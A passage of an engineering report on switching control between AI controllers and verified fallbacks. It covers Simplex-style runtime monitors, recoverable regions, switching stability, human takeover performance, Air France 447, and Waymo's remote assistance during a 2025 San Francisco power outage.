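Aviation regulators have dealt with this conflict by making the permitted jolt depend on the circumstances. eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, the American rule for autopilots in large aircraft, requires a quick disengagement control on both pilots' control wheels. In normal conditions, disengagement may cause only a minor transient, which might slightly increase the crew's work or cause passengers some discomfort. In rare or abnormal conditions, the rule allows a significant transient, which could cause non-fatal injuries, as long as the pilots can recover without exceptional skill or strength.

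When an aircraft remains out of trim, the autopilot has to keep applying force to hold it steady. If the autopilot disengages, this force disappears and the aircraft may lurch. The rule does not let the autopilot stay in control until a smooth exit is possible, but the FAA's guidance, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), says the crew should be told about the condition beforehand, a principle it calls "Bark before Bite". A cooling plant could do the same by showing the operator how far the valves and setpoints would move if rule-based control took over now.

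A plant can also treat routine overrides and emergencies differently. For a routine override, it can use back-calculation and a slow ramp. In an emergency, the fallback can start from a stored setting known to suit the present load, and accept a jump. In the example, loading a valve position of 60% would mean a jump of 50 points, which is better than an hour of overheating. Adding cooling quickly wastes energy and strains the machines, but removing it quickly may let the servers overheat, so it makes sense to ramp cooling up faster than down.

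The operator can take control immediately and then choose how quickly to make the correction. McMillan describes start-up sequences that first transfer control smoothly, then change the setpoint in one step to reach the new target sooner. McMillan cautions that the step change works well only if it doesn't upset other equipment. Several loops drawing on the same chilled water could easily disturb one another.

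### Blending the two controllers

Some recent research gradually blends the two controllers' commands instead of switching between them. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual method. The equipment receives (1 − σ) times the learned controller's command plus σ times the fallback's, and σ rises from 0 to 1 as the system approaches a safety limit.

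*Quattro* (2025) blends a learned controller with a conventional one in this way, using a score for how far the system is from its target. The conventional controller has full control below a lower threshold, and the learned one has full control above an upper threshold. Halfway between the thresholds, each controller contributes half of the command. *BlenDAgger* (2026) applies the idea to human intervention, mixing a person's corrections with a robot's commands instead of handing over control completely.

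*Humanoid Hanoi* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a gradual handover helps. Its simulated humanoid robot stacks boxes and switches between learned controllers for walking, lifting and placing. The researchers replaced each abrupt switch with a ten-step interpolation between the old and new commands and changed nothing else. For three sets of controllers, the share of tasks completed rose from 21% to 32%, from 19% to 32% and from 16% to 38%. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so chance could explain part of the smallest gain but probably not the largest. A robot that never switched its low-level controller completed 47% of tasks.

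A stumbling robot tolerates disturbances much less well than a building full of cold water, and the experiment used only learned controllers. Still, the result shows that a brief jolt can ruin a task that both controllers can do.

Blending has drawbacks as a way to override an AI controller. Jäger and colleagues point out that two sensible commands can cancel each other out. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the averaged command steers straight into it. They also note that a blended system is difficult to prove safe, and they chose a hard switch for their own robot. An operator who no longer trusts the AI controller will not want it to supply half of the command, and if the connection has failed, it can't supply any. A ramp that starts from the last executed command avoids both of these problems.

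### Returning control to the AI

Returning control from the rules to the AI controller is rarely urgent, so operators can wait until the plant is steady. But an AI controller has no integral term that an engineer can set to the right value. Ai-OPs recommends including the command the equipment is currently receiving among the model's inputs, so that the model can learn to continue from there. This is weaker than back-calculation, which matches the live command by arithmetic, because a model that has learned to start close to that command may still fail to do so in unfamiliar conditions.

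A fixed limit outside the model is more dependable. In *From Data to Valves*, the software allows each new valve command to differ from the last executed one by at most 10 points, regardless of which controller issued it. If the rules have left the valve at 41% and the AI controller chooses 65%, the valve moves to 51%, then 61%, then 65%. The software also holds each command for three five-minute cycles and ignores changes of less than 2 points. Unless an operator intervenes, the AI must spend at least five hours in shadow mode before it can take control. In shadow mode, the system records the AI's commands without carrying them out.

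Shadow mode also lets operators compare the AI's proposed command with the live one and switch when the two are close. However, the AI in this system has so far run only in shadow mode, so the limits have not yet been used to smooth a real return. Evidence from working plants is generally limited, since the published analysis of the Trane experiments leaves out the hours just after each handover.

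## When must a machine make the switch?

A person can make the switch only if the plant leaves enough time for it. Suppose a server hall is at 24°C and must not exceed 32°C. A fault makes the AI controller cut the cooling, and the hall warms by one degree a minute. The fallback needs three minutes to stop the rise, because chillers have to start and cold water has to reach the hall. In those three minutes the hall warms by another three degrees, so the switch has to come by 29°C, five minutes after the fault. In general, the time available is

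(limit − starting temperature) / rate of warming − time the fallback needs

which here is 8/1 − 3 = 5 minutes.

These five minutes have to cover everything the operator does. If an alarm sounds at 27°C, the operator has two minutes left to see it, judge whether it is real and make the switch. Someone at the control desk may manage this, but someone inspecting a cooling tower on the roof probably won't. If the hall warms by only 0.1 degrees a minute, the operator has 77 minutes and can investigate first. The switch should be automatic wherever the time available is shorter than the time people need to respond reliably. Researchers have measured that response time mainly for drivers and pilots.

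A monitor that runs only when the AI controller acts can also be too slow, so it needs its own, faster schedule. Suppose both run every five minutes, and the hall is at 28°C at one check. This is below the switching point, so the AI stays in control, and by the next check the hall is at 33°C. To be safe with five-minute checks, the monitor would have to switch at any reading above 24°C, the hall's normal temperature. With a check every ten seconds, it could wait until about 28.8°C.

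The monitor also has to act before the limit is broken. The failovers in Google's data centres and the Trane buildings responded after a limit was broken. In this hall, a monitor that waited for 32°C would let the temperature reach 35°C, so waiting is safe only if the limit is well below the temperature that does harm.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for an automatic switch is the Simplex architecture. Researchers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems, as Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. It has three parts:

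- An advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody has proved safe. Here this is the AI controller.
- A baseline controller, which serves as the fallback. Engineers have verified it, meaning that they have proved mathematically that it keeps the plant within its limits under stated assumptions.
- A switching monitor, which decides whose commands reach the equipment.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback doesn't have to do the AI controller's whole job. It might just bring a robot to a stop.

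Even a verified fallback can't rescue a plant from every state. The states from which it can keep the plant safe indefinitely form the recoverable region. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a simulated rover whose fallback starts by braking as hard as possible. The rover's stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its maximum deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, it needs 0.2 metres to stop. It must also stay at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and the researchers add a centimetre for what its sensors might miss. The rover is therefore in the recoverable region at full speed only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away, while at half speed 0.26 metres is enough.

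In the server hall, the recoverable region ends at 29°C when the temperature is rising by 1°C a minute, and at 31.7°C when it is rising by 0.1°C a minute. A fixed temperature threshold does not account for the rate of rise.

The monitor must switch from the AI controller to the fallback before the AI takes an action that could move the plant out of the recoverable region. Let s be the plant's present state, a the AI's proposed action, f(s, a) the resulting state, and R the recoverable region. The monitor allows the action if f(s, a) is in R, and otherwise switches to the fallback. If the action could lead to several states, all of them must be in R, and the plant must not break a limit on the way.

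This rule keeps the plant safe however badly the AI controller behaves. If the plant starts in R, every action the monitor allows leaves it in R. When the monitor rejects an action, the fallback takes over while the plant is still in R. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI works, so it remains valid after the AI is retrained.

### Finding the edge of the recoverable region

Engineers can calculate the rover's recoverable region with one line of arithmetic. For most plants, they can only calculate a smaller region that is provably inside the true one. The monitor then switches earlier than necessary, which is safer than switching too late.

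Nesti and colleagues tested this on a real pendulum, which a small neural network balanced upright on a motorised arm. They approximated the recoverable region with an ellipsoid, so the monitor could reduce two angles and two speeds to a single number, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region. Computing it took less than half a microsecond, and the monitor ran every two milliseconds. After a strong push, the monitor switched to a conventional controller, which steadied the pendulum before the neural network resumed control. The monitor also checked that the network was still sending fresh commands, and it ran in an isolated part of the computer so a crash of the AI software wouldn't disable it.

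In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues use a barrier certificate to decide when to switch from the AI to the fallback. The certificate is a function of the plant's state that is negative in every unsafe state and, once positive, stays positive while the fallback is in control. At each step, the monitor estimates what the function's value would be one step later if the AI's command were carried out. It subtracts the largest possible error in that estimate and switches if the result is zero or less. It also switches if the plant is about to leave the range in which the error bound holds.

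The researchers tested this on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, where the voltage had to stay within 3% of its target. With a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage, the monitor switched about three steps before a violation would have occurred. At 3.2 milliseconds per step, the margin was about nine milliseconds, far too short for a person to intervene. The researchers also searched 100,000 starting states for small changes to the inputs that would make a trained neural network fail. In the five cases they found, the network broke the voltage limit when it ran alone, and the monitor prevented every violation.

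A region that is too small wastes much of the AI controller's ability. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes software that enlarges the region while the plant runs. When the AI proposes an action that would leave the known region, the software checks whether the fallback could keep the plant safe from the resulting states. If so, it adds those states to the region and the AI stays in control. Otherwise, it searches for a short sequence of commands that would bring the plant back into the region, and adds that sequence to the fallback.

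In tests with a simulated racing car, the first lap needed many extensions and later laps needed about 40 each. An extension took less than a second, compared with about 10 milliseconds for an ordinary check. A cooling plant could easily tolerate a one-second delay. Searching for new command sequences was much slower, and ten simulated laps took 4 hours on one track and 18 on another. Maderbacher and colleagues recommend doing this search in a simulator before deployment.

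The software tries to add a block of neighbouring states each time. Over 15,000 control cycles, quadrupling the block size cut the number of extensions from 2,945 to 803 but raised the number of switches to the fallback from 123 to 268, because larger blocks are harder to prove safe.

Jäger and colleagues do more of the calculation in advance, computing a separate region for each range of curves in their robot's path. The monitor uses only the regions that apply to the path ahead. A cooling plant could similarly use a larger region on a cool night than on a hot afternoon. Jäger and colleagues also provide several fallbacks, and the AI keeps control as long as at least one could recover from the AI's next action. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide.

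### Returning control to the AI

In the original Simplex designs, the advanced controller stayed disabled after a switch until someone re-enabled it. Neural Simplex, a version by Phan and colleagues, returns control to the AI automatically and retrains it while the fallback runs the plant.

The condition for returning control to the AI has to be stricter than the condition for leaving it there, or control would soon switch back. Phan and colleagues' rover switches away from the AI when an obstacle would be closer than 0.41 metres at full speed, but returns to it only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. In Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, the monitor switches away from the AI when the index reaches 1 and returns to it below 0.1. Engineers call this gap between thresholds hysteresis. In the server hall, the monitor might switch away from the AI at 29°C and return to it at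 25°C. Another option is to simulate the AI controller from the present state and return control only if it would not trigger another switch soon.

During retraining, the AI receives a large penalty for each action that the monitor would reject, although the machine never carries these actions out. Phan and colleagues tested the rover's AI before and after about 71,000 retraining updates, using the same 1,000 starting positions. Runs with an action that would trigger a switch fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles were the same in training and testing, so the gain could be smaller with different obstacles.

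They also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its fallback can only turn off the pump and can't remove insulin already in the body, so the monitor has to switch well before blood sugar gets too low. The researchers deliberately undertrained the AI. The monitor switched to the fallback in 250 of the first 400 runs, but in none of the remaining 9,600.

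Returning control to the AI automatically works well after a passing disturbance, such as a push. It works less well after a software fault, because the plant will settle under the fallback even if nobody has repaired the AI. Simulating the AI's next actions can reveal some of these faults, but not those the simulation leaves out. A sensible compromise is to allow one or two automatic returns a day and require a person's approval for any more.

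### Why frequent switching can destabilise a plant

In another test by Maderbacher and colleagues, an AI controller kept filling a pair of water tanks at a high, constant rate. When the tanks were nearly full, control alternated rapidly between the AI and the fallback, which kept closing the inlet valve. This prevented an overflow, but in a real plant it would wear out the valve.

Alternating between two controllers can also make a plant unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own. To prove that a controller is stable, engineers look for a measure of the plant's total error, called a Lyapunov function, that always falls while that controller runs. Two controllers often need different functions, and an error that is small by one measure may be large by the other.

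Suppose x is the error in a hall's air temperature and y is the error in its water temperature, both in degrees. The AI controller always reduces x² + 4y², and the rules always reduce 4x² + y². At first the water is 1 degree off and the air is on target, so the AI's measure is 4. While the AI corrects the water, the air may drift almost 2 degrees off with the measure still just below 4.

If the rules take over now, their measure starts at almost 16. While they correct the air, the water may drift almost 4 degrees off. If the AI then takes over again, the air may drift almost 8 degrees off. Either controller would have removed the errors if it had run long enough, but each switch came too soon.

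The errors therefore have to shrink enough between switches to make up for the jump in the measure at each one. Jäger and colleagues mention a minimum dwell time, meaning a minimum time between switches, as one way to ensure this. A less strict version limits only the average:

τ > ln μ / λ

Here τ is the average time between switches, and ln is the natural logarithm. λ is the rate at which each controller reduces its own measure, so that after t minutes the measure is at most e^(−λt) times its starting value. μ is the largest factor by which one measure can exceed the other in the same state. Over an average interval between switches, the measure falls to at most e^(−λτ) times its starting value, and at a switch it can grow by a factor of up to μ. The combined factor, μe^(−λτ), is below 1 exactly when τ is greater than ln μ / λ.

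In the example, μ is 4. If λ is 0.1 per minute, τ has to be more than 1.386/0.1, or about 14 minutes. The bound on the error grows by 47% per switch if the switches are 10 minutes apart, and falls by 46% per switch if they are 20 minutes apart.

The condition applies to the average interval between switches, so it permits a few quick switches if longer intervals make up for them. The system can therefore leave AI control immediately in an emergency and apply the waiting time only to the return. In the server hall, the monitor could require both a temperature of 25°C and at least 14 minutes of rule-based control before returning control to the AI.

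The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some plants tolerate faster switching. It assumes that both controllers aim for the same state. If the AI holds the water at 5.5°C and the rules hold it at 7.0°C, the plant will move between the two however long the intervals are. It also assumes that both controllers are stable at a known rate, whereas Simplex assumes nothing about the AI. Engineers would therefore have to estimate λ for the AI from operating records and allow a generous margin.

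Even if the estimate is wrong, a correct monitor keeps the plant in the recoverable region, no matter how often it switches. The dwell time mainly prevents oscillation and wear within that region.

### The cost of false switches

A monitor that switches early will sometimes switch when nothing is wrong. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) studied this trade-off with a simulated six-rotor drone. The drone's fallback turned off the rotors and opened a parachute, so an unnecessary switch ended the mission. Without a monitor, random winds carried the drone out of its permitted airspace in about a quarter of flights.

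The researchers compared a monitor that opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the boundary with one that had learned to weigh the drone's distance and velocity and the wind. The learned monitor consistently struck a better balance between needless parachute openings and missed exits. The same reasoning applies to the server hall, where 28°C and falling is safer than 27°C and rising fast.

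A false switch does much less harm in a cooling plant than in the drone. If an AI controller saves 10% of the cooling energy, running an hour a week under the rules needlessly wastes about 0.06% of the energy the rules would use in a week. The monitor can therefore be cautious, but if it checks every minute and is wrong once in a thousand checks, it makes about 1.4 needless switches a day. Waiting for a second reading would prevent many of them, but in the example the temperature rises one degree for each minute of waiting.

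### When nobody has verified the rules

A more basic objection is that the conventional rules in a cooling plant may not be a verified fallback. Engineers usually trust them because they have worked for years. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes data-centre cooling rules as having verified performance in this sense. However, Maderbacher and colleagues point out that Simplex loses all its safety guarantees if the fallback has not been formally verified. In the Trane buildings, the rules sometimes broke the same limits as the AI.

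Yang and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee that needs no such proof. At every step, the AI's total penalty so far, which could measure overheating, may exceed what the rules would have accumulated by at most a set percentage plus a fixed allowance per step. This prevents the AI from doing much worse than the rules, but if the rules would have overheated the hall, the AI may do so too. The method also needs known bounds on how strongly the plant responds to changes. Yang and colleagues give cooling as a motivating example, but they tested the method on scheduling computing work to reduce carbon emissions.

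Another solution is to check the fallback's plan at each step instead of verifying the fallback in advance, as in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021). The AI proposes a command, and an unverified fallback adds a sequence of commands that should keep the system safe afterwards. The monitor simulates the AI's command followed by the fallback's commands. If the combined sequence is safe, the monitor stores it and carries out the AI's command. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the monitor continues with the last sequence that passed.

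In one simulation, twelve robots had to cross a circle without coming within 1.7 units of each other. The monitor rejected the proposed sequence ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and the smallest separation was 1.724 units. In another, F-16 aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle, with collision-avoidance neural networks as the fallback. When three aircraft relied on these networks alone, two came within 175 feet of each other, below the 500 feet that defines a near collision. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the smallest separation was 1,602 feet.

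Black-Box Simplex also interfered less. The networks alone kept four aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, which required large detours, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet.

The last command in each stored sequence has to remain safe indefinitely. This is easy for a car that can park, but harder for a cooling plant, because a setting that is safe in the morning may be inadequate in the afternoon. Operators who can't produce a proof or a good simulation can test the rules directly by starting them with the hall at 25°C, then 26°C, and so on, and recording how far the temperature rises each time. These tests can identify starting temperatures from which the rules kept the hall safe, but they don't prove that the rules always will, and the results apply only to similar weather and loads.

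### Wrong models and shared sensors

All these monitors except the simplest thresholds use a model to predict the plant's behaviour. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that theirs needs an accurate model, but say that conventional control theory does too. A monitor that lets the AI go close to the limit still leaves little room for error in the model. In their largest simulation, fifteen aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart, so a model error of one foot could have broken the 1,500-foot requirement. That would have caused no harm, because the requirement was three times the near-collision distance.

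Engineers can allow for errors if they can bound their size. In the robot simulation, Mehmood and colleagues had the monitor calculate every position consistent with a given amount of sensor noise, which took about 1.5 milliseconds. Nesti and colleagues varied the numbers in their pendulum model by 5% and found no unrecoverable states on the boundary of their estimated region, though they note that such sampling can't give an absolute guarantee.

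A faulty sensor can be worse than an imperfect model, because the AI, the rules and the monitor may all depend on it. If the hall's thermometer reads 3 degrees too low, the monitor switches at a true temperature of 32°C, and the hall reaches 35°C before the fallback stops the rise. A second monitor using the same thermometer would also switch too late. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the architecture to perception, argues for different algorithms or kinds of sensor because they are less likely to fail together. In the server hall, the monitor could have its own thermometers and switch when their readings differ from the AI's by more than a degree. The rules would then need to use the higher reading, because otherwise they could rely on the faulty thermometer that triggered the switch.

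## How well do people take over by hand?

A driver or pilot often has only seconds to take over manually from automation that has been running for hours. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued more than forty years ago that automation makes people worse at taking over.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which usually includes handling abnormal conditions. The operator therefore no longer does the easy work every day but still has to do the hardest work occasionally.

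When experienced operators move a plant to a new output level, they make few adjustments and the plant settles quickly, while beginners make it swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that the finer parts of this skill, such as judging how much to adjust and when, fade without use. After a long spell of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like a beginner. If the plant then starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether a fault or their own corrections are causing it.

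Operators' knowledge of the plant also fades, because people remember best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

Even a skilled operator may not know the current state of the plant. Operators of manual plants sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over at once must make decisions with much less information.

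A takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, so the person needs more skill than usual and fewer other things to do. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

Her paper makes an argument and does not report an experiment. The studies it cites on manual skill compare experienced operators with beginners, so they show how much experience helps but not how quickly the skill fades. Later researchers have tested parts of the argument, mostly with drivers, pilots and doctors.

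### How long drivers take

In a typical takeover experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator while the car drives itself. The volunteer may be reading, watching a film or using a phone. Then a tone sounds, the seat vibrates or a hazard appears, such as a crashed car blocking the lane. Takeover time is the time from this signal until the volunteer brakes, steers or presses a button to take control.

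Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To find out why, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
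|---|---|
| Long rather than short time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device rather than having free hands | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed rather than alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task rather than no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover rather than the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound rather than a purely visual signal | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. The large difference between handheld and hands-free tasks suggests that much of the delay comes from putting the device down. But takeover time doesn't measure whether drivers understand the traffic, and a driver who looks up from a fixed screen and brakes promptly may still not have understood it.

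Drivers also take longer when they have more time. They took an average of 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. The highest average, almost 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so a long takeover time does not always mean that the driver is slow.

The average takeover time is a poor basis for deciding how much warning a car should give. Suppose drivers take 2.7 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of one second, and their times follow the skewed (log-normal) distribution common for human reactions. One driver in a hundred would then need more than 5.8 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 75 metres in 2.7 seconds and about 160 metres in 5.8 seconds. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, make the same point about the meta-analysis, noting that collisions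 are outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

Real takeovers may also be slower than those in the laboratory. Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. Volunteers in these experiments often expect something to happen, and many face several takeovers in an hour, whereas the owner of a reliable car may go months without one. The one-second improvement between the first and second takeover suggests that recent experience makes people faster.

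### Control after the takeover

A driver who reacts in two seconds may still swerve into the next lane. Researchers also measure the quality of a takeover, for example by how close the car comes to an obstacle, how hard the driver brakes or how far the car drifts in its lane. They use so many measures that their results are difficult to combine, and the meta-analysis covers only takeover time.

Evidence suggests that a quick takeover isn't always a good one. Zhang and colleagues cite Radlmayr and Bengler's review of eleven studies, which found that drivers given more time took over later but controlled the car better. This fits Bainbridge's point about the up-to-date picture, since a driver can use the extra seconds to check the mirrors and choose between braking and steering. Radlmayr and Bengler considered anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another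 review considered ten seconds adequate. Both figures are well above the average takeover time.

A carmaker that tried only to shorten takeover times could make takeovers worse. An earlier warning is more useful than a more alarming one, but the automation must detect in advance that it is nearing its limits. This may be impossible when a sensor fails suddenly.

### Air France Flight 447

Such a failure led to the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the flight from recorders recovered from the Atlantic two years later. The Airbus A330 was carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet. Around 2:00 a.m. the captain left the cockpit, leaving one copilot flying and the other assisting.

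The aircraft measured its speed with pitot probes, small tubes that face into the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked them, and the measured speeds became inconsistent. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic control of engine thrust.

The flight controls also changed mode. In normal law, the usual mode, computers limit the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Normal law prevents this even if a pilot holds the stick all the way back. Without reliable speeds, the computers switched to alternate law, which has no such limit and only warns of a stall. In the version used for this kind of fault, the stick also moves the roll controls directly, instead of setting how fast the aircraft rolls as it does in normal law. The blocked probes had therefore disabled the autopilot and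 the stall protection, and left the pilots with false speed readings.

The copilot who was flying announced almost immediately that he had the controls, so he would have scored well in a takeover-time experiment, but he then handled the aircraft much less well. When it started to roll to the right, he moved the stick rapidly from side to side, nearly from one stop to the other. He also pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, which made the aircraft climb and lose speed. The other copilot noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. The flying copilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

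One of the speed displays was correct again after 29 seconds. But 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, at 2:10:51, a continuous stall warning began. The copilot increased thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection. At about that moment the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute. The computers treat the angle measurements as invalid when all measured speeds are below 60 knots, and the stall warning depends on those measurements. When the copilot later began to correct his error by pushing the nose down, which is how a pilot recovers from a stall, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone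 on board.

In a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the BEA attributed the copilot's excessive movements to startle and emotional shock when the autopilot disconnected. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* says that neither copilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure and that neither had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. It adds that they had no training with unreliable airspeed, but the BEA's records show that both had done a simulator exercise on it in the previous six months. One exercise evidently did not prepare them for the real event, which came at night and without warning.

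An accident report can show in detail how a takeover failed, but not how often crews succeed in similar conditions. It is also weak evidence that skills fade, because the copilots may never have learned to fly this aircraft by hand at that altitude.

### Do skills fade?

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether manual flying skills fade by asking 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' control of the aircraft and scanning of the instruments were mostly intact, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental work of manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

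These findings support only part of Bainbridge's argument. The pilots' manual skills had held up better than she predicted, while their thinking had suffered more. However, the researchers tested a small group once and had no record of how well the pilots flew before they relied on automation, so some of the weaknesses may have been there already. The pilots also knew they would be flying by hand, so the experiment is weak evidence of how pilots perform when startled.

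One study of doctors does include a measurement from before the automation. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. For each period, they measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

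This share fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be quite small. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The study can't establish that AI caused the decline, because it didn't randomly assign examinations to the two periods. The review notes that the season, a longer-term trend or a change in the mix of patients could have contributed. For example, if doctors tended to use AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the examinations without it would have found fewer even if the doctors had lost no skill. The study also can't distinguish lost skill from reduced effort. A doctor used to the marks on the screen may search less carefully when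 they are missing, and this might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

The endoscopists also knew before each examination that they would have no AI and had time to prepare, rather than having to take over from a failing machine. Their results are therefore more relevant to an operator who plans to run a plant by hand for a day than to a pilot whose autopilot has just disconnected.

Evidence from data centres is even thinner. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) describes skill decay as an often overlooked risk, and reports that 40% of surveyed operators saw fewer human errors as a potential benefit of AI, down 11 percentage points from 2025. These figures measure operators' opinions, not how well they can run a plant by hand.

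### When hundreds of cars need help at once

A pilot is the fallback for one aircraft, but a small group of people can be the fallback for a whole fleet, as at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Its remote assistants answer questions from a car's software when it is uncertain, but they do not steer the car. The software can accept or reject their answers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

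This ratio can work if cars run into difficulty at different times. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo had designed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sent an assistant a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment.

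Waymo (2026) reported no notable problems at dark traffic signals in the first hours after noon, in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed, so some cars stood at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

A system can cope for hours and then fail quickly once requests arrive faster than its assistants can answer them. Suppose 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. At 130 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 160, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute, and after ten minutes a new request has to wait almost a minute and a half. The waiting cars also hold up traffic, which can create new difficulties for other cars.

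Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Waymo points out that some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the car in the rest. The 96% figure includes cars that drove on after half an hour as well as those that drove on after two minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

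The SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reported from the hearing that the city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo said that the surge in requests that had left cars stuck also slowed the hotline.

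Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The two are hard to separate, though, because either more assistants or software that asked less often would have shortened the queue. Each car cautiously asked and waited, but this was safe for the fleet only as long as someone answered quickly.

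Even if assistants had answered promptly, some streets might have stayed blocked. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so certain cars had to move first. An assistant who handles each request separately may not see which ones.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its director of product management explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the company can also notify the whole fleet of a regional power cut, so cars no longer need to send a request at each dark signal. For this situation, Waymo has largely replaced a human fallback with an automatic one.

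The change removes a human check, but how much safety that check provided is unclear. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often assistants help their cars. Without that figure, outsiders can't work out how often the help is wrong or how large a surge in requests the assistants could handle.

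Telling the fleet about a power cut also doesn't help with other events that affect many cars at once. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A company can't write a rule for every such event in advance, so it needs either enough assistants for the worst hour or cars that can get out of the way of traffic without human help.

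## Do people keep watching a system that rarely fails?

The pilots of Flight 447 knew at once that their autopilot had disconnected. An AI controller may go wrong without any such signal, and if the switching monitor also fails to detect the fault, the operator will discover it only by checking the plant. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have tested whether people keep checking when an automated system works well.

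### Missed failures in the laboratory

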